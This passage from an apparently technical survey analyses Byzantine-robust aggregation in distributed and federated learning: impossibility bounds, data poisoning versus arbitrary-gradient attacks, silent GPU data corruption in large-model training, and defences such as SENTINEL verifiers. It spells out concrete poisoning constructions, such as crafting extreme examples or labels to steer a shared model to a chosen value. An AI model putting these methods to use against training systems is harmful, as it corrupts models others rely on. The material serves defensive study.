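Krum's guarantee also stops holding near a minimum, but where it stops depends on the noise in the honest gradients rather than on C. If the honest gradients were exact and identical, Krum would return the right vector all the way to the optimum, while an average clipped at a fixed C would not. With noisy gradients, the first condition can hold everywhere only if the noise vanishes along with the gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* criticises the 2017 analysis for relying on this assumption, which real training often violates.

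### Why no rule survives a Byzantine half

Suppose half of the workers are Byzantine. Half of the workers, group A, send the vector g, and the other half, group B, send −g. If A is honest, the true gradient is g, and condition (i) requires the server's expected output to have a positive inner product with g. If B is honest, the true gradient is −g, and the inner product with g must be negative. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, so its expected output is the same even if it makes random choices, and the inner product cannot be positive in one case and negative in the other.

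If more than half of the workers are Byzantine, some of them can form a group as large as the honest one and copy this behaviour while the rest send zero, so the two cases again look identical.

The limit does not depend on how Blanchard and colleagues define resilience. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove that it also applies to the final model produced by any deterministic algorithm. With two workers, a Byzantine one can behave exactly like an honest worker whose loss has its minimum at a different point. If the two minima are more than 2ε apart, no model lies within ε of both. More rounds of training don't help the server tell which worker is honest. For that, it would need outside information, such as its own trusted data set.

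### The error that remains below one half

An honest majority removes this tie, but some ambiguity remains. Suppose ten workers, one of them Byzantine, report gradients with a single entry. Eight send 0, one sends 9 and one sends −9. The honest average is 1 if the worker that sent −9 is Byzantine, and −1 if the worker that sent 9 is Byzantine. Any answer the server gives is wrong by at least 1 in one of the two cases.

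*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* measures such errors against the largest distance between two honest vectors, which is 9 in this example. No rule can guarantee an error below f/(n − f) times that distance, or 1/9 × 9 = 1. Reducing the error further requires bringing the honest vectors closer together.

Whether the differences between honest vectors can be reduced depends on their cause. Larger batches or momentum will reduce a difference caused by an unlucky mini-batch, but one caused by a worker's unusual data will return every round. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the final error into a part due to noise and a part due to differences between the honest workers' data (heterogeneity). The noise part shrinks as the workers compute more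 gradients, though Byzantine workers increase the number needed, and adding honest workers does not fully make up for this. The heterogeneity part never disappears, however long training runs.

Gupta and Vaidya (2020) show in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* that, for convex losses, the server can find the honest workers' optimum exactly if and only if any n − 2f honest workers would lead it to the same optimum as all the honest workers together. Liu and colleagues extend this to approximate answers. If leaving out up to f workers from some group of n − f can move the optimum by more than ε, no algorithm can guarantee an error of ε or less. If leaving them out never moves the optimum by more than ε, an error of 2ε is achievable, although the algorithm in their proof takes too much computation to be practical.

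Heterogeneity can also lower the tolerable share of Byzantine workers. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) assume that the variance of the honest workers' gradients is at most G² + B²‖g‖², where g is their average. G² covers the disagreement that remains at the optimum, and B describes how quickly disagreement grows with the gradient. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a finite error on all such problems unless the Byzantine share, f/n, is below 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half when B is 0, a third when B is 1 and a sixth when B is 2.

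The proof gives most of the honest workers almost flat losses. Suppose three of ten workers have steep losses with a minimum at some distant point z, three have equally steep losses with a minimum at 0, and the remaining four have almost flat losses with a minimum at 0. The optimum is 0 if the first three are Byzantine, but close to z if the second three are, because the four flat losses hardly affect it. The server cannot tell which case it is in, and the flatter those four losses are, the further away z can be. Below the limit, the loss exceeds its minimum by at least G²f/(8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)) in the worst case, where μ measures how steeply the honest workers' average loss curves. With ten workers, μ = 0.1 and G = B = 1, this is 0.18 for one Byzantine worker and 3.75 for three.

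In *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning Employing Normalized Gradients on Non-IID Datasets*, Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2024) use a method that is close to clipping but seems to avoid this error. The server scales every message to length 1 before averaging, much as clipping with a very small C would make all messages equally long. They prove that the gradient can approach zero even with heterogeneous data, if workers send exact gradients and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The method tolerates any Byzantine share below one half if all honest gradients point the same way, and any share below one third if they may differ from the overall direction by up to 60 degrees.

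This does not contradict the lower bounds, because the proof assumes the angle limit holds everywhere. If every honest gradient points within 60 degrees of the overall gradient, honest gradients cannot cancel out and can only reach zero together. The honest workers must therefore share an optimum, but phones with different owners generally do not share one.

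## Is averaging still unsafe if bad workers can corrupt only their data?

A Byzantine worker can send the server any numbers, but many real attackers have less freedom. Someone who marks spam emails as harmless can influence a spam filter without touching the software that computes the gradients. In this kind of attack, called data poisoning, the worker follows the training algorithm correctly, but some or all of its data are corrupt. Whether averaging is safe against data poisoning depends mostly on how far corrupt data can move a gradient.

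### What a poisoned worker can send

In Boudou and colleagues' definition, the attacker builds the corrupt data set before training starts. Let Q̃(x) be the average loss on that data set. In round t the poisoned worker sends ∇Q̃(xₜ), or an estimate of it from a mini-batch. Apart from the random draw, its message depends only on the current model, so it can react to other workers only through their effect on the model. The exact gradient also can't change abruptly if its rate of change is at most L, since moving the model a distance r then changes it by at most Lr.

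A Byzantine worker can do everything a poisoned worker can, because it could compute the same gradients and send them. A poisoned worker is more limited, especially when the model is a neural network. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network. Most vectors are therefore not the gradient of any single image.

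### Does Lemma 1 survive?

By Lemma 1, a Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector in every round. A worker that can corrupt only its data can't do this, but it may still be able to choose the final model.

Suppose five workers train a model with one parameter, x, and the loss on an example y is (x − y)². The four honest workers' examples average 3. The fifth worker wants the model to end at 103, so it fills its data set with the number 503. The average gradient is then zero at x = (4 × 3 + 503)/5 = 103. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model gets from 3 to within 1 of the target in 21 rounds. A Byzantine worker could produce the same result in one round.

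The poisoned worker needs to know roughly what the honest data look like. If it wrongly assumed that they averaged 0, it would use 515, and the model would end at 105.4.

The attack requires implausibly extreme data. If the server could ensure that every example lay between 0 and 10, the fifth worker could move the final model only to between 2.4 and 4.4. In general, let A be the largest possible distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average. With f poisoned workers among n, the average moves by at most (f/n)A. Averaging therefore limits the damage when A is finite, much as clipping each message does, but if A has no limit, one worker can still move the model anywhere in this example.

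Some models limit A automatically. In softmax regression, a simple method for sorting examples into classes, the gradient for one example is found by multiplying its input by an error between −1 and 1 for each class. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gradient is therefore at most twice as long as the input vector whatever the label, so an attacker who can change only labels cannot exceed this limit.

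Neural networks are harder to analyse. Bouaziz and colleagues let an attacker choose new poisoned images in every round, which is more freedom than the usual definition allows. With plain averaging and ordinary stochastic gradient descent, three of four training runs diverged when 1% of each batch was poisoned. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales the averaged gradient, poisoning 20% of each batch lowered the best accuracy only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, though training took several times longer. When the attacker sent gradients instead of images, corrupting 1% of the batch reduced the model to guessing with either optimiser.

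### When the two threats are equivalent

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that attackers who corrupt only their data can sometimes produce the same final models as attackers who send arbitrary gradients. The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each worker i has its own model θᵢ and the server holds a common model ρ. Training minimises the workers' losses plus a penalty, such as λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖², for the distance between each worker's model and the common one. Each worker sends the gradient of its penalty, and the server sums these gradients.

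The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate, and messages from the Byzantine worker that converge to a fixed vector. It also requires that any worker supplying enough honest data end up with its intended personal model, whatever data the others supply. The paper proves this property for linear and logistic regression. Under these conditions, if a Byzantine worker can bring the common model to some target, a poisoned worker can bring it as close to that target as desired, and the converse also holds.

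The proof turns the messages into data:

1. Let g be the vector towards which the Byzantine worker's messages settle.
2. Find a personal model θ for which the penalty's gradient at the target is g. With the squared penalty, θ = target − g/(2λ).
3. Generate many examples and label them with θ. Training then gives the worker the personal model θ, so it sends approximately g.

In the one-parameter example, a Byzantine worker could hold the model at 103 by sending −800. With λ = 1, step 2 gives θ = 103 + 400 = 503, which is the number the poisoned worker used.

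In linear regression, a bad worker can produce any gradient g with a single example. If the model predicts θ · q for an input q, and the loss is half the squared error, then the example with input g and answer θ · g − 1 has the gradient g at θ. To cancel the gradients of N workers, both g and θ must grow in proportion to N, so the answer grows as N². A basic check for outliers could catch this example. The attacker could instead use on the order of N² examples with inputs of ordinary size, or about a million for 1,000 workers.

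Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested this on handwritten digits with ten honest workers, each holding 6,000 images. The attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty, and 2,000 artificial images were enough to carry it out by data poisoning. Each example's gradient is limited in this classification task, but the workers send gradients of the penalty, which have no limit when the penalty is squared.

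If the penalty is λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖, without the square, no valid message can be longer than λ, and the server rejects any that is. The equivalence still holds, but now both attackers are equally restricted. The attack on the digits failed with this penalty.

The theorem does not cover deep neural networks, because many different parameter settings compute the same function, so no single model is best for a worker. The paper suggests applying the theorem to the last layer alone, with the other layers fixed. The theorem also excludes attackers whose messages never converge, and it compares only the final models, not how quickly training reaches them.

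### Is a Byzantine defence excessive?

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, a server facing only poisoned data can't have a better guarantee than one facing Byzantine workers. Suppose that the variance of the honest workers' gradients is at most ζ², and that the squared length of their average gradient is always at least 2μ times the excess loss (the loss above its minimum). Then f poisoned workers among n can force any gradient-based algorithm to end with an excess loss of the order of (f/n)ζ²/μ. A trimmed mean combined with momentum achieves the same order even against Byzantine workers, provided their share stays clearly below one half.

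The lower bound relies on the same ambiguity as Su and Vaidya's impossibility proof, in which nobody can tell whether an unusual participant is honest or faulty. Poisoned data are enough to create this ambiguity, because a faulty worker can use data that an honest worker might have held. Being able to send arbitrary vectors would not make the ambiguity worse.

The number of rounds needed also grows similarly under both threats. The part of this number that depends on noise is proportional to 1 + f, although the proofs for the two threats match only when the loss has about the same curvature in all directions.

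The paper also considers honest workers that each have b corrupt examples among m. If the workers trim their own gradients before sending them, the corrupt examples add an error of the order of (b/m)σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance between one worker's examples. If workers differ from one another more than a single worker's examples do, the same amount of corruption therefore does more harm when it fills a few workers' data sets than when it is spread across all of them. Farhadkhani and colleagues expect this in practice because workers' data often differ greatly.

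### When the plain average does better

These worst cases allow the poisoned data to be anything. Peng and colleagues study label poisoning, where only the labels are wrong, and find that the plain average can then do better than robust rules.

To see why, suppose every input is the same, so the model only has to learn the probability p that a label is positive. With logistic regression, a worker with a share s of positive labels sends the gradient p − s. Under averaging, p converges to the mean of the workers' shares. The table compares averaging with the median when poisoned workers label every example negative.

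| Honest workers' shares | Poisoned workers | Right answer | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine at 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| six at 1, three at 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| four at 0.8 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The median is exactly right when the honest workers agree, because it discards the poisoned worker's gradient. When they disagree, it also discards the gradients of three honest workers, which causes more error than the poisoned data causes in the average. A single Byzantine worker could push the average to p = 0 by sending 8 in every round, but a worker that can corrupt only its labels can't do this, because its gradient always stays between −1 and 1.

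The first version of the paper, by Peng, Li and Ling at the IJCAI conference, gives simple bounds for workers that send exact gradients. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. If a robust rule stays within ρξ of the honest average, its lasting error, measured as the squared length of the gradient, is at most 10ρ²ξ². For plain averaging, the bound is 10(f/n)²A².

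No robust rule can have a ρ below f/(n − 2f), or below 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. Averaging therefore has a smaller bound than even a robust rule that reached this minimum if A is less than 1.25ξ with one poisoned worker among ten, or less than 2.5ξ with three. Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that treats the workers alike can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)² times the smaller of A² and ξ². Averaging is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when A is no larger than ξ.

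For softmax regression, A and ξ are of similar size when each honest worker has examples of only one class. A worker whose 2s are labeled 7 then stands out no more than an honest worker that has only 7s. When all workers have similar data, ξ is small but A is not, so robust rules have the advantage.

In the experiments, one poisoned worker out of ten changed each digit's label from b to 9 − b. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network, in per cent. Centred clipping limits how far each message can pull the result, FABA removes outlying messages, and LFighter looks for a tight cluster of poisoned gradients and discards it.

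| Workers' data | Poisoned worker's labels | Average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar | all changed | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| uneven | all changed | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| very uneven | correct | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| very uneven | all changed | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The average did best in the last row, but the third row shows that it already had most of that lead without an attack. The wrong labels lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, about as much as they lowered FABA's and more than they lowered that of the other three rules. It was still the most accurate because the robust rules had already lost accuracy by discarding or limiting honest messages. In the second row, FABA and LFighter beat it by 11 points. The phrase "more robust" in the paper's title is therefore true of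 the average's final accuracy on very uneven data, but not of its resistance to the attack.

The paper found a similar pattern with softmax regression on digits. Averaging was clearly the worst rule when all workers had similar data and the best when each worker had images of only one digit. It was also the best on CIFAR-10 when each worker had one class. In these single-class tests, the poisoned worker held every example of its class, so no rule could have learned that class correctly.

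The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the extended version in 2025. A sequel, *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), removes the server and has workers exchange models with their neighbours. The performance of robust rules then depends on which workers are connected. If an honest worker combines its own model with those of two neighbours, one of them poisoned, a third of its inputs are bad, even if only one worker in ten is poisoned overall. Repeated averaging spreads every worker's influence across the whole network, so its performance depends on the overall share of poisoned workers instead. In a test with ten workers, each holding data for a single digit, a weighted average performed well on two differently shaped networks, while five robust rules did much worse than it on one of them. Peng and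 colleagues say that their limit on A does not hold for general data poisoning, where attackers can also change the inputs.

### Sensitivity to a single example

The 2024 comparison of the two threats let honest workers draw fresh examples in every round, but in practice they usually reuse a fixed data set. Boudou and colleagues find that, with a fixed data set, Byzantine workers can harm the model's performance on unseen data more than workers with poisoned data can.

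The analysis measures uniform stability. A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one honest example changes the expected loss on any given example by at most ε. The model's expected loss on new data then differs from its expected loss on the training data by at most ε.

Their main results concern a robust rule called SMEA, not plain averaging. SMEA averages the n − f messages that vary least in their most variable direction. Suppose the losses are convex, no example's gradient is longer than C, each honest worker has m examples, and training lasts T rounds at learning rate γ. With f poisoned workers, SMEA is stable to within

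2γC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)).

The first term is the instability that comes from defending against poisoned workers, and the second is the ordinary effect of one example. With 15 workers, five of them poisoned, and 1,000 examples per worker, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.0001.

To prove this, Boudou and colleagues compare two training runs that differ in one honest example. In any round, SMEA may choose different groups of n − f workers in the two runs, but the groups differ in at most f members. The shared members do not increase the distance between the two models, because gradient steps on a smooth convex loss never move two points farther apart if the learning rate is small enough. Replacing one member with another changes the sum of gradients by at most 2C, and the server divides that sum by n − f.

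Swaps can cause this much instability. Suppose three workers send 0, −1 and 0.999, and the third is poisoned. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.999, and gets about 0.5. If changing one of the first worker's 100 examples makes that worker send −0.01 instead of 0, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and SMEA gets about −0.5. A plain average would have moved by only about 0.003.

Byzantine workers can cause more instability than poisoned ones, because neither their message length nor their data set is fixed. If f is at least n/3, the instability can be at least of the order of γC²T√(f/(n − 2f)). The earlier example with nine workers, in which three Byzantine workers sent 2 until an honest message changed, is an instance of the construction used to prove this. In general, half of the honest workers send C and half send −C. The Byzantine workers send a number just far enough above C that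 SMEA groups them with some of the honest workers that send C and discards all those that send −C. With 48 Byzantine workers among 100 and C = 1, they send 2.88 and the server's result is 2.73, whereas poisoned workers could never push it above 1.

As in the example with nine workers, the Byzantine workers watch the messages and get themselves discarded as soon as one honest message changes, so the two runs move further apart in every round. Workers that can corrupt only their data cannot time their removal this way.

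Ignoring constant factors, the ratio between the two kinds of instability is (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). With 100 workers, this is about 2 when 34 are bad, 2.6 when 45 are bad and 5.2 when 49 are bad, so the ratio becomes large only when nearly half the workers are bad. Nobody has proved that it grows this way when fewer than a third are bad. In a simulation with 15 workers, Byzantine attacks caused a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data than data corruption did, for every number of bad workers from one to seven.

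This is consistent with the 2024 result. Training error depends on how accurately the server estimates each step, and in the worst case both threats degrade that estimate equally. Stability depends on how far two nearly identical runs can drift apart, which the regularity of real gradients helps limit.

Plain averaging avoids SMEA's swaps. When workers can corrupt only their data, averaging their gradients is ordinary gradient descent on the honest and false data combined. The model learns from the false data, but for smooth convex losses training remains stable, and one honest example has no more influence than usual. Byzantine workers remove this protection too, because they can send any vector in response to a changed example.

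### What the average guarantees under each threat

| Bad workers can | Effect on one round's average | Effect on the final model |
|---|---|---|
| send anything | any vector, every round | one worker can choose it |
| choose a fixed data set without limits | depends on the model; any vector at one chosen point in linear regression | one worker can choose it in linear regression |
| change only labels, with A finite | a shift of at most (f/n)A | a lasting error of order (f/n)²A² |

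A server may be able to turn Byzantine workers into poisoned ones, which can corrupt only their data. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a worker show, without revealing its data, that its message is the correct gradient on a data set it committed to in advance and that the data lie within a permitted range. This would rule out examples like the 503 but would not show that the labels are true, so they recommend using a robust rule as well. Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that this advice suits workers with similar data better than workers whose data have little in common.

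## Do real training systems contain Byzantine workers?

In 2017, a reviewer of the Krum paper could not think of a case in which someone would need both many machines and protection against many bad ones. Large training runs now use tens of thousands of processors, and a few of them return wrong results. How closely bad workers resemble the omniscient, colluding adversary assumed in the proofs depends largely on who owns the machines. In a data centre, one owner controls all the machines, and some of the hardware is faulty. Federated learning relies on phones or institutions that an attacker might take over, and some newer projects accept computers from strangers on the internet.

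### Faulty processors in data centres

A defective processor can return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts at 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions. Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Heavy use during training can expose defects that factory tests miss, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

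Meta's figure counts only corruption that stopped a job. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ran for 35 million GPU-hours on training jobs at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three caused a visible failure. The 18 incidents amount to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. The corruption arose in computation and memory, never in communication between machines, which error-detecting codes protect. The detector also caught a software bug that wrote data to the wrong part of memory.

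*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the same company. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many make errors only in particular calculations with particular numbers. The errors also vary. One GPU's results were off by less than 0.001. On another, which Lei and colleagues tested, repeating the same multiplication produced three different wrong answers: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. Such varied errors support the SIFT aircraft computer designers' refusal to assume anything about how a unit fails.

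### How much the errors change training

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. Their software made healthy machines produce identical results down to the last bit, so any difference within a pair came from a fault.

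To measure the error within one step, they copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every step. The largest error in any gradient was 5.1% of the true gradient's length, and on eight of the 15 machines the error stayed below 1%. Averaging would dilute such errors. If one of 32 workers sends a gradient with a 5.1% error, the average changes by about 0.16% of one gradient's length. To reverse the average, that worker would have to send a vector 63 times as long as an honest one, pointing in the opposite direction.

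The researchers then let the errors accumulate. The training loss stayed almost identical to that of the healthy machines, but the parameters drifted away from theirs. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, but then its parameters drifted quickly too. The parameters drifted at similar rates on most of the machines, although some made far more errors than others, which suggests that a small disturbance can put training on a different path. That path need not be worse. When the researchers adapted an existing model to question-answering tasks, the faulty machines changed its answers no more than reshuffling the training data did.

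The one serious exception was a machine on which the loss jumped near the end of training for one task, and the resulting model scored zero. Similar jumps earlier in training did no lasting harm because the model had time to recover.

Each model in this study trained entirely on one faulty machine, so no healthy workers diluted the errors. But the models may have been too small, or the runs too short, to show every kind of damage. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study that also used faulty hardware, found that invalid values appeared when training larger models.

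In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained LLaMA models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. To create faults, they flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Each number was stored as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a few digits. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. Flipping its highest bit often produced NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined operation such as ∞ − ∞.

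Faults did the most harm when they occurred while the GPU was computing gradients. The gradient's length, normally about 2, jumped to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs and to infinity in others. The parameters diverged from those of a fault-free run even when the loss did not. The table shows how the smallest model's final loss depended on how often one severe fault occurred over 1,000 steps.

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
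|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

These rates are much higher than those in production, as Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge. In longer runs, with a fault about once every 100 steps, the final loss rose by 0.08 to 0.12, and each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps.

### How one invalid value spreads

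The average has a breakdown point of 1/n, so one faulty worker is enough to ruin it. A worker that sends NaN does this without any knowledge of the other gradients. If 9,999 workers send valid numbers for some parameter and one sends NaN, the average for that parameter is NaN, because any sum that includes NaN is NaN. If the system then clips the averaged gradient, it multiplies every entry by the limit divided by the gradient's length. That length is also NaN, so every entry becomes NaN, and the next update sets every parameter in the model to NaN.

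A very large number can instead make clipping discard every worker's contribution for a round. The common 32-bit format can represent 10²⁰ but not its square, 10⁴⁰, so the computed length of the gradient is infinite. Clipping then multiplies the gradient by C/∞, which is zero, and the model moves only by the momentum left from earlier rounds. Altenbernd and colleagues observed this on one GPU and warn that in distributed training a single faulty worker could waste the work of thousands.

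### Why operators detect and recompute

A data centre's owner can repeat a suspicious calculation, which the server in the Byzantine model cannot easily do. Repeating a calculation also helps the owner find and remove the faulty GPU. A robust rule would leave that GPU in place, and could discard useful gradients in every round to guard against an event that happens about once a week. Rules like Krum are also hard to combine with an all-reduce.

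Lei and colleagues' detector runs checks that take little compute during training and repeats suspicious calculations when GPUs would otherwise be idle. Once it confirms an error, the operators remove the faulty GPU and restart from the last saved model. This procedure slowed training by 0.86%. Zheng and colleagues' system starts after something has gone wrong. It divides the cluster into two groups that process the same data and looks for the first point where their results differ. It has handled 40 incidents, and training usually resumes within an hour. Unlike the replication that Blanchard and colleagues rejected, the system repeats only a few steps, after an alarm.

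Altenbernd and colleagues instead watched for sudden changes in the size of the parameter updates and repeated any suspicious step. This restored the fault-free loss in all three of their models and slowed training by about 1%. However, they switched the faults off during the repeated step, which a real system cannot do.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective defence on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, each trained on six GPUs. It injected 813 faults, about one per step, and each fault flipped four bits in either 10 or 100,000 numbers. Without the defence, the smaller faults raised the final loss by about 0.02, and the larger ones made training diverge. With it, the final loss stayed within 0.001 of a fault-free run, and training slowed by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen.

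In tests with smaller models, faults in the queries and keys, the numbers a language model uses to decide which earlier words are relevant, hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end, so TrainSDC always computes them twice. Faults elsewhere in the forward pass caused larger but briefer disturbances. To find those, TrainSDC compares how much each worker's layers amplify their input with the median for the other workers. It uses this median to find faulty workers but still averages the gradients. The check caught only 17 of 48 small faults in Llama and 7 of 48 in Qwen, but in the full tests the undetected faults did little damage.

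Xia and colleagues assume that faults are transient, so a second attempt will be correct. All the faults Lei and colleagues found in production were permanent defects that returned on the same GPUs, but they were intermittent. When the team ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong. A second attempt will therefore often succeed, but the GPU must still be removed.

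The Byzantine model fits data centres in one respect because a faulty GPU can send almost anything. But its assumption of an omniscient, colluding adversary is too strong for the known faults, which affect a few GPUs among thousands and are neither coordinated nor deliberate. These studies looked for defects, however, so they provide little evidence about sabotage by someone with access to the cluster.

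### How many phones could an attacker control?

In federated learning, the concern is deliberate attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers have greatly exaggerated the danger. Researchers who study attacks commonly assume that the adversary controls up to 25% of the participants, and some who design defences assume up to 50%. Google's Gboard had about a billion installations, so an adversary would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

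They consider only two kinds of attacker realistic for such systems. One corrupts training data in advance without seeing the model. The other fully controls a few devices, sees the models they receive, and can send any update. The table shows the percentage of correct answers they report for plain averaging. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Data set | No attack | 0.1% of clients send updates from corrupt data | 0.01% of clients send malicious updates |
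|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that averaging is "highly robust" in practice, which they say contradicts earlier claims that it cannot converge with even one compromised client. That conclusion seems generous, because one malicious client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 points on two of the three data sets.

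The results are consistent with Lemma 1, which concerns a worker that takes part in every round. If 0.01% of phones are compromised and the server draws 6,500 at random, about 52% of rounds will include no compromised phone. The model can recover in those rounds, but in the others, a compromised phone that can send any vector still has the power the lemma describes. The study covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues could insert with one attacker in a single round.

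The study's results favour simple defences over no defence. With 1% of clients compromised, existing robust rules usually lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Limiting the length of each update protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did, and limiting how much data each client can contribute worked well against corrupt data. Elaborate rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, averaging and length limits both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, and Krum only 46.9%.

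### The reply from attack researchers

One reply is that an attacker may not need to break into any phones. Mouri and colleagues point to attacks that use fake clients, which one person can run cheaply on emulators. If the server accepts them, the number of genuine phones no longer indicates how much an attack would cost. They concede that this is harder in systems that verify their participants. The dispute therefore depends partly on how well the operator can tell a real phone from an emulated one.

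Other researchers have accepted the criticism and changed their tests. *BadSampler* (2024) presents a new attack, adopts the production settings that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, and argues that an attack should have to work under them. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) agrees that many earlier attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions. It notes that random client selection, small numbers of compromised devices, and the lack of any way to give a malicious update extra weight may greatly reduce an attacker's influence.

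Worst-case analysis also covers weaker attackers, but that doesn't show that an operator should accept a less accurate trained model to guard against the strongest ones. For phones, the usual Byzantine fault model greatly overstates the share of attackers and how regularly they take part. Its assumption that attackers are omniscient is also unrealistic, but this matters less because an attacker can defeat a plain average without omniscience. In Gboard's current system, where secure hardware computes the gradients, a compromised phone can corrupt data but cannot send an arbitrary gradient.

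The argument from numbers does not apply to federations of institutions, which may have only a few members. In the federation of three US nuclear-weapons laboratories described earlier, one compromised member would be a third of the workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that corrupt data had no effect in their tests of federations of institutions, even with plain averaging, and they consider malicious updates unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Contracts can discourage cheating, but they don't stop an outsider from breaking into one member's computers. A single Byzantine worker with full control of its messages is therefore a reasonable assumption for these federations, while several colluding members are less likely.

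### Training with strangers' computers

Few organisations can afford a data centre big enough to train a large language model. Some projects instead combine computers that volunteers or paid participants offer over the internet. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that copes with computers that crash, leave or lose their connection. The system cut training time by up to 45% in the paper's tests, but it does not tolerate dishonest participants or other Byzantine faults.

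A home computer usually cannot hold a large model, so these projects often divide the model's layers among several computers, a method called pipeline parallelism. The first computer runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the outputs, called activations, to the next. The last one computes the loss. The computers then pass gradients of the loss with respect to the activations back along the chain, and each uses these gradients to compute the updates to its own layers.

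Robust aggregation does not fit the messages that computers pass along a training pipeline. In ordinary data-parallel training, honest gradients all estimate the same vector, so the median of several can replace any one of them. In a pipeline, eight computers that hold the same layers process eight different batches of text. The next computer in each chain needs the activations for its own batch, and the median of all eight would mix unrelated texts. An early error can also grow as it passes through later layers, and an honest computer further along may then appear to be its source.

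*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted computers called verifiers between the stages of the pipeline. Each verifier keeps a running average of the messages from its stage and measures how far each new message departs from that average. The system excludes a worker that exceeds the allowed deviation five times, although long periods without a violation reduce the count. It excludes a worker immediately for an extreme deviation.

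In the main test, 128 workers, eight at each of 16 stages, trained a Llama-3 model with 600 million parameters. Two workers at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers were active at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Message altered | Final loss without verifiers | Final loss with verifiers | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
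| Send only zeros | activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | all |
| Hide within normal variation (99% setting) | activations | 7.68 | 3.83 | all |
| Send a vector from 100 steps earlier | gradients | 10.16 | 3.83 | all |
| Reverse the vector | gradients | 3.89 | 3.89 | none |
| Flip 1% of the signs at random | gradients | 3.98 | 3.99 | none |

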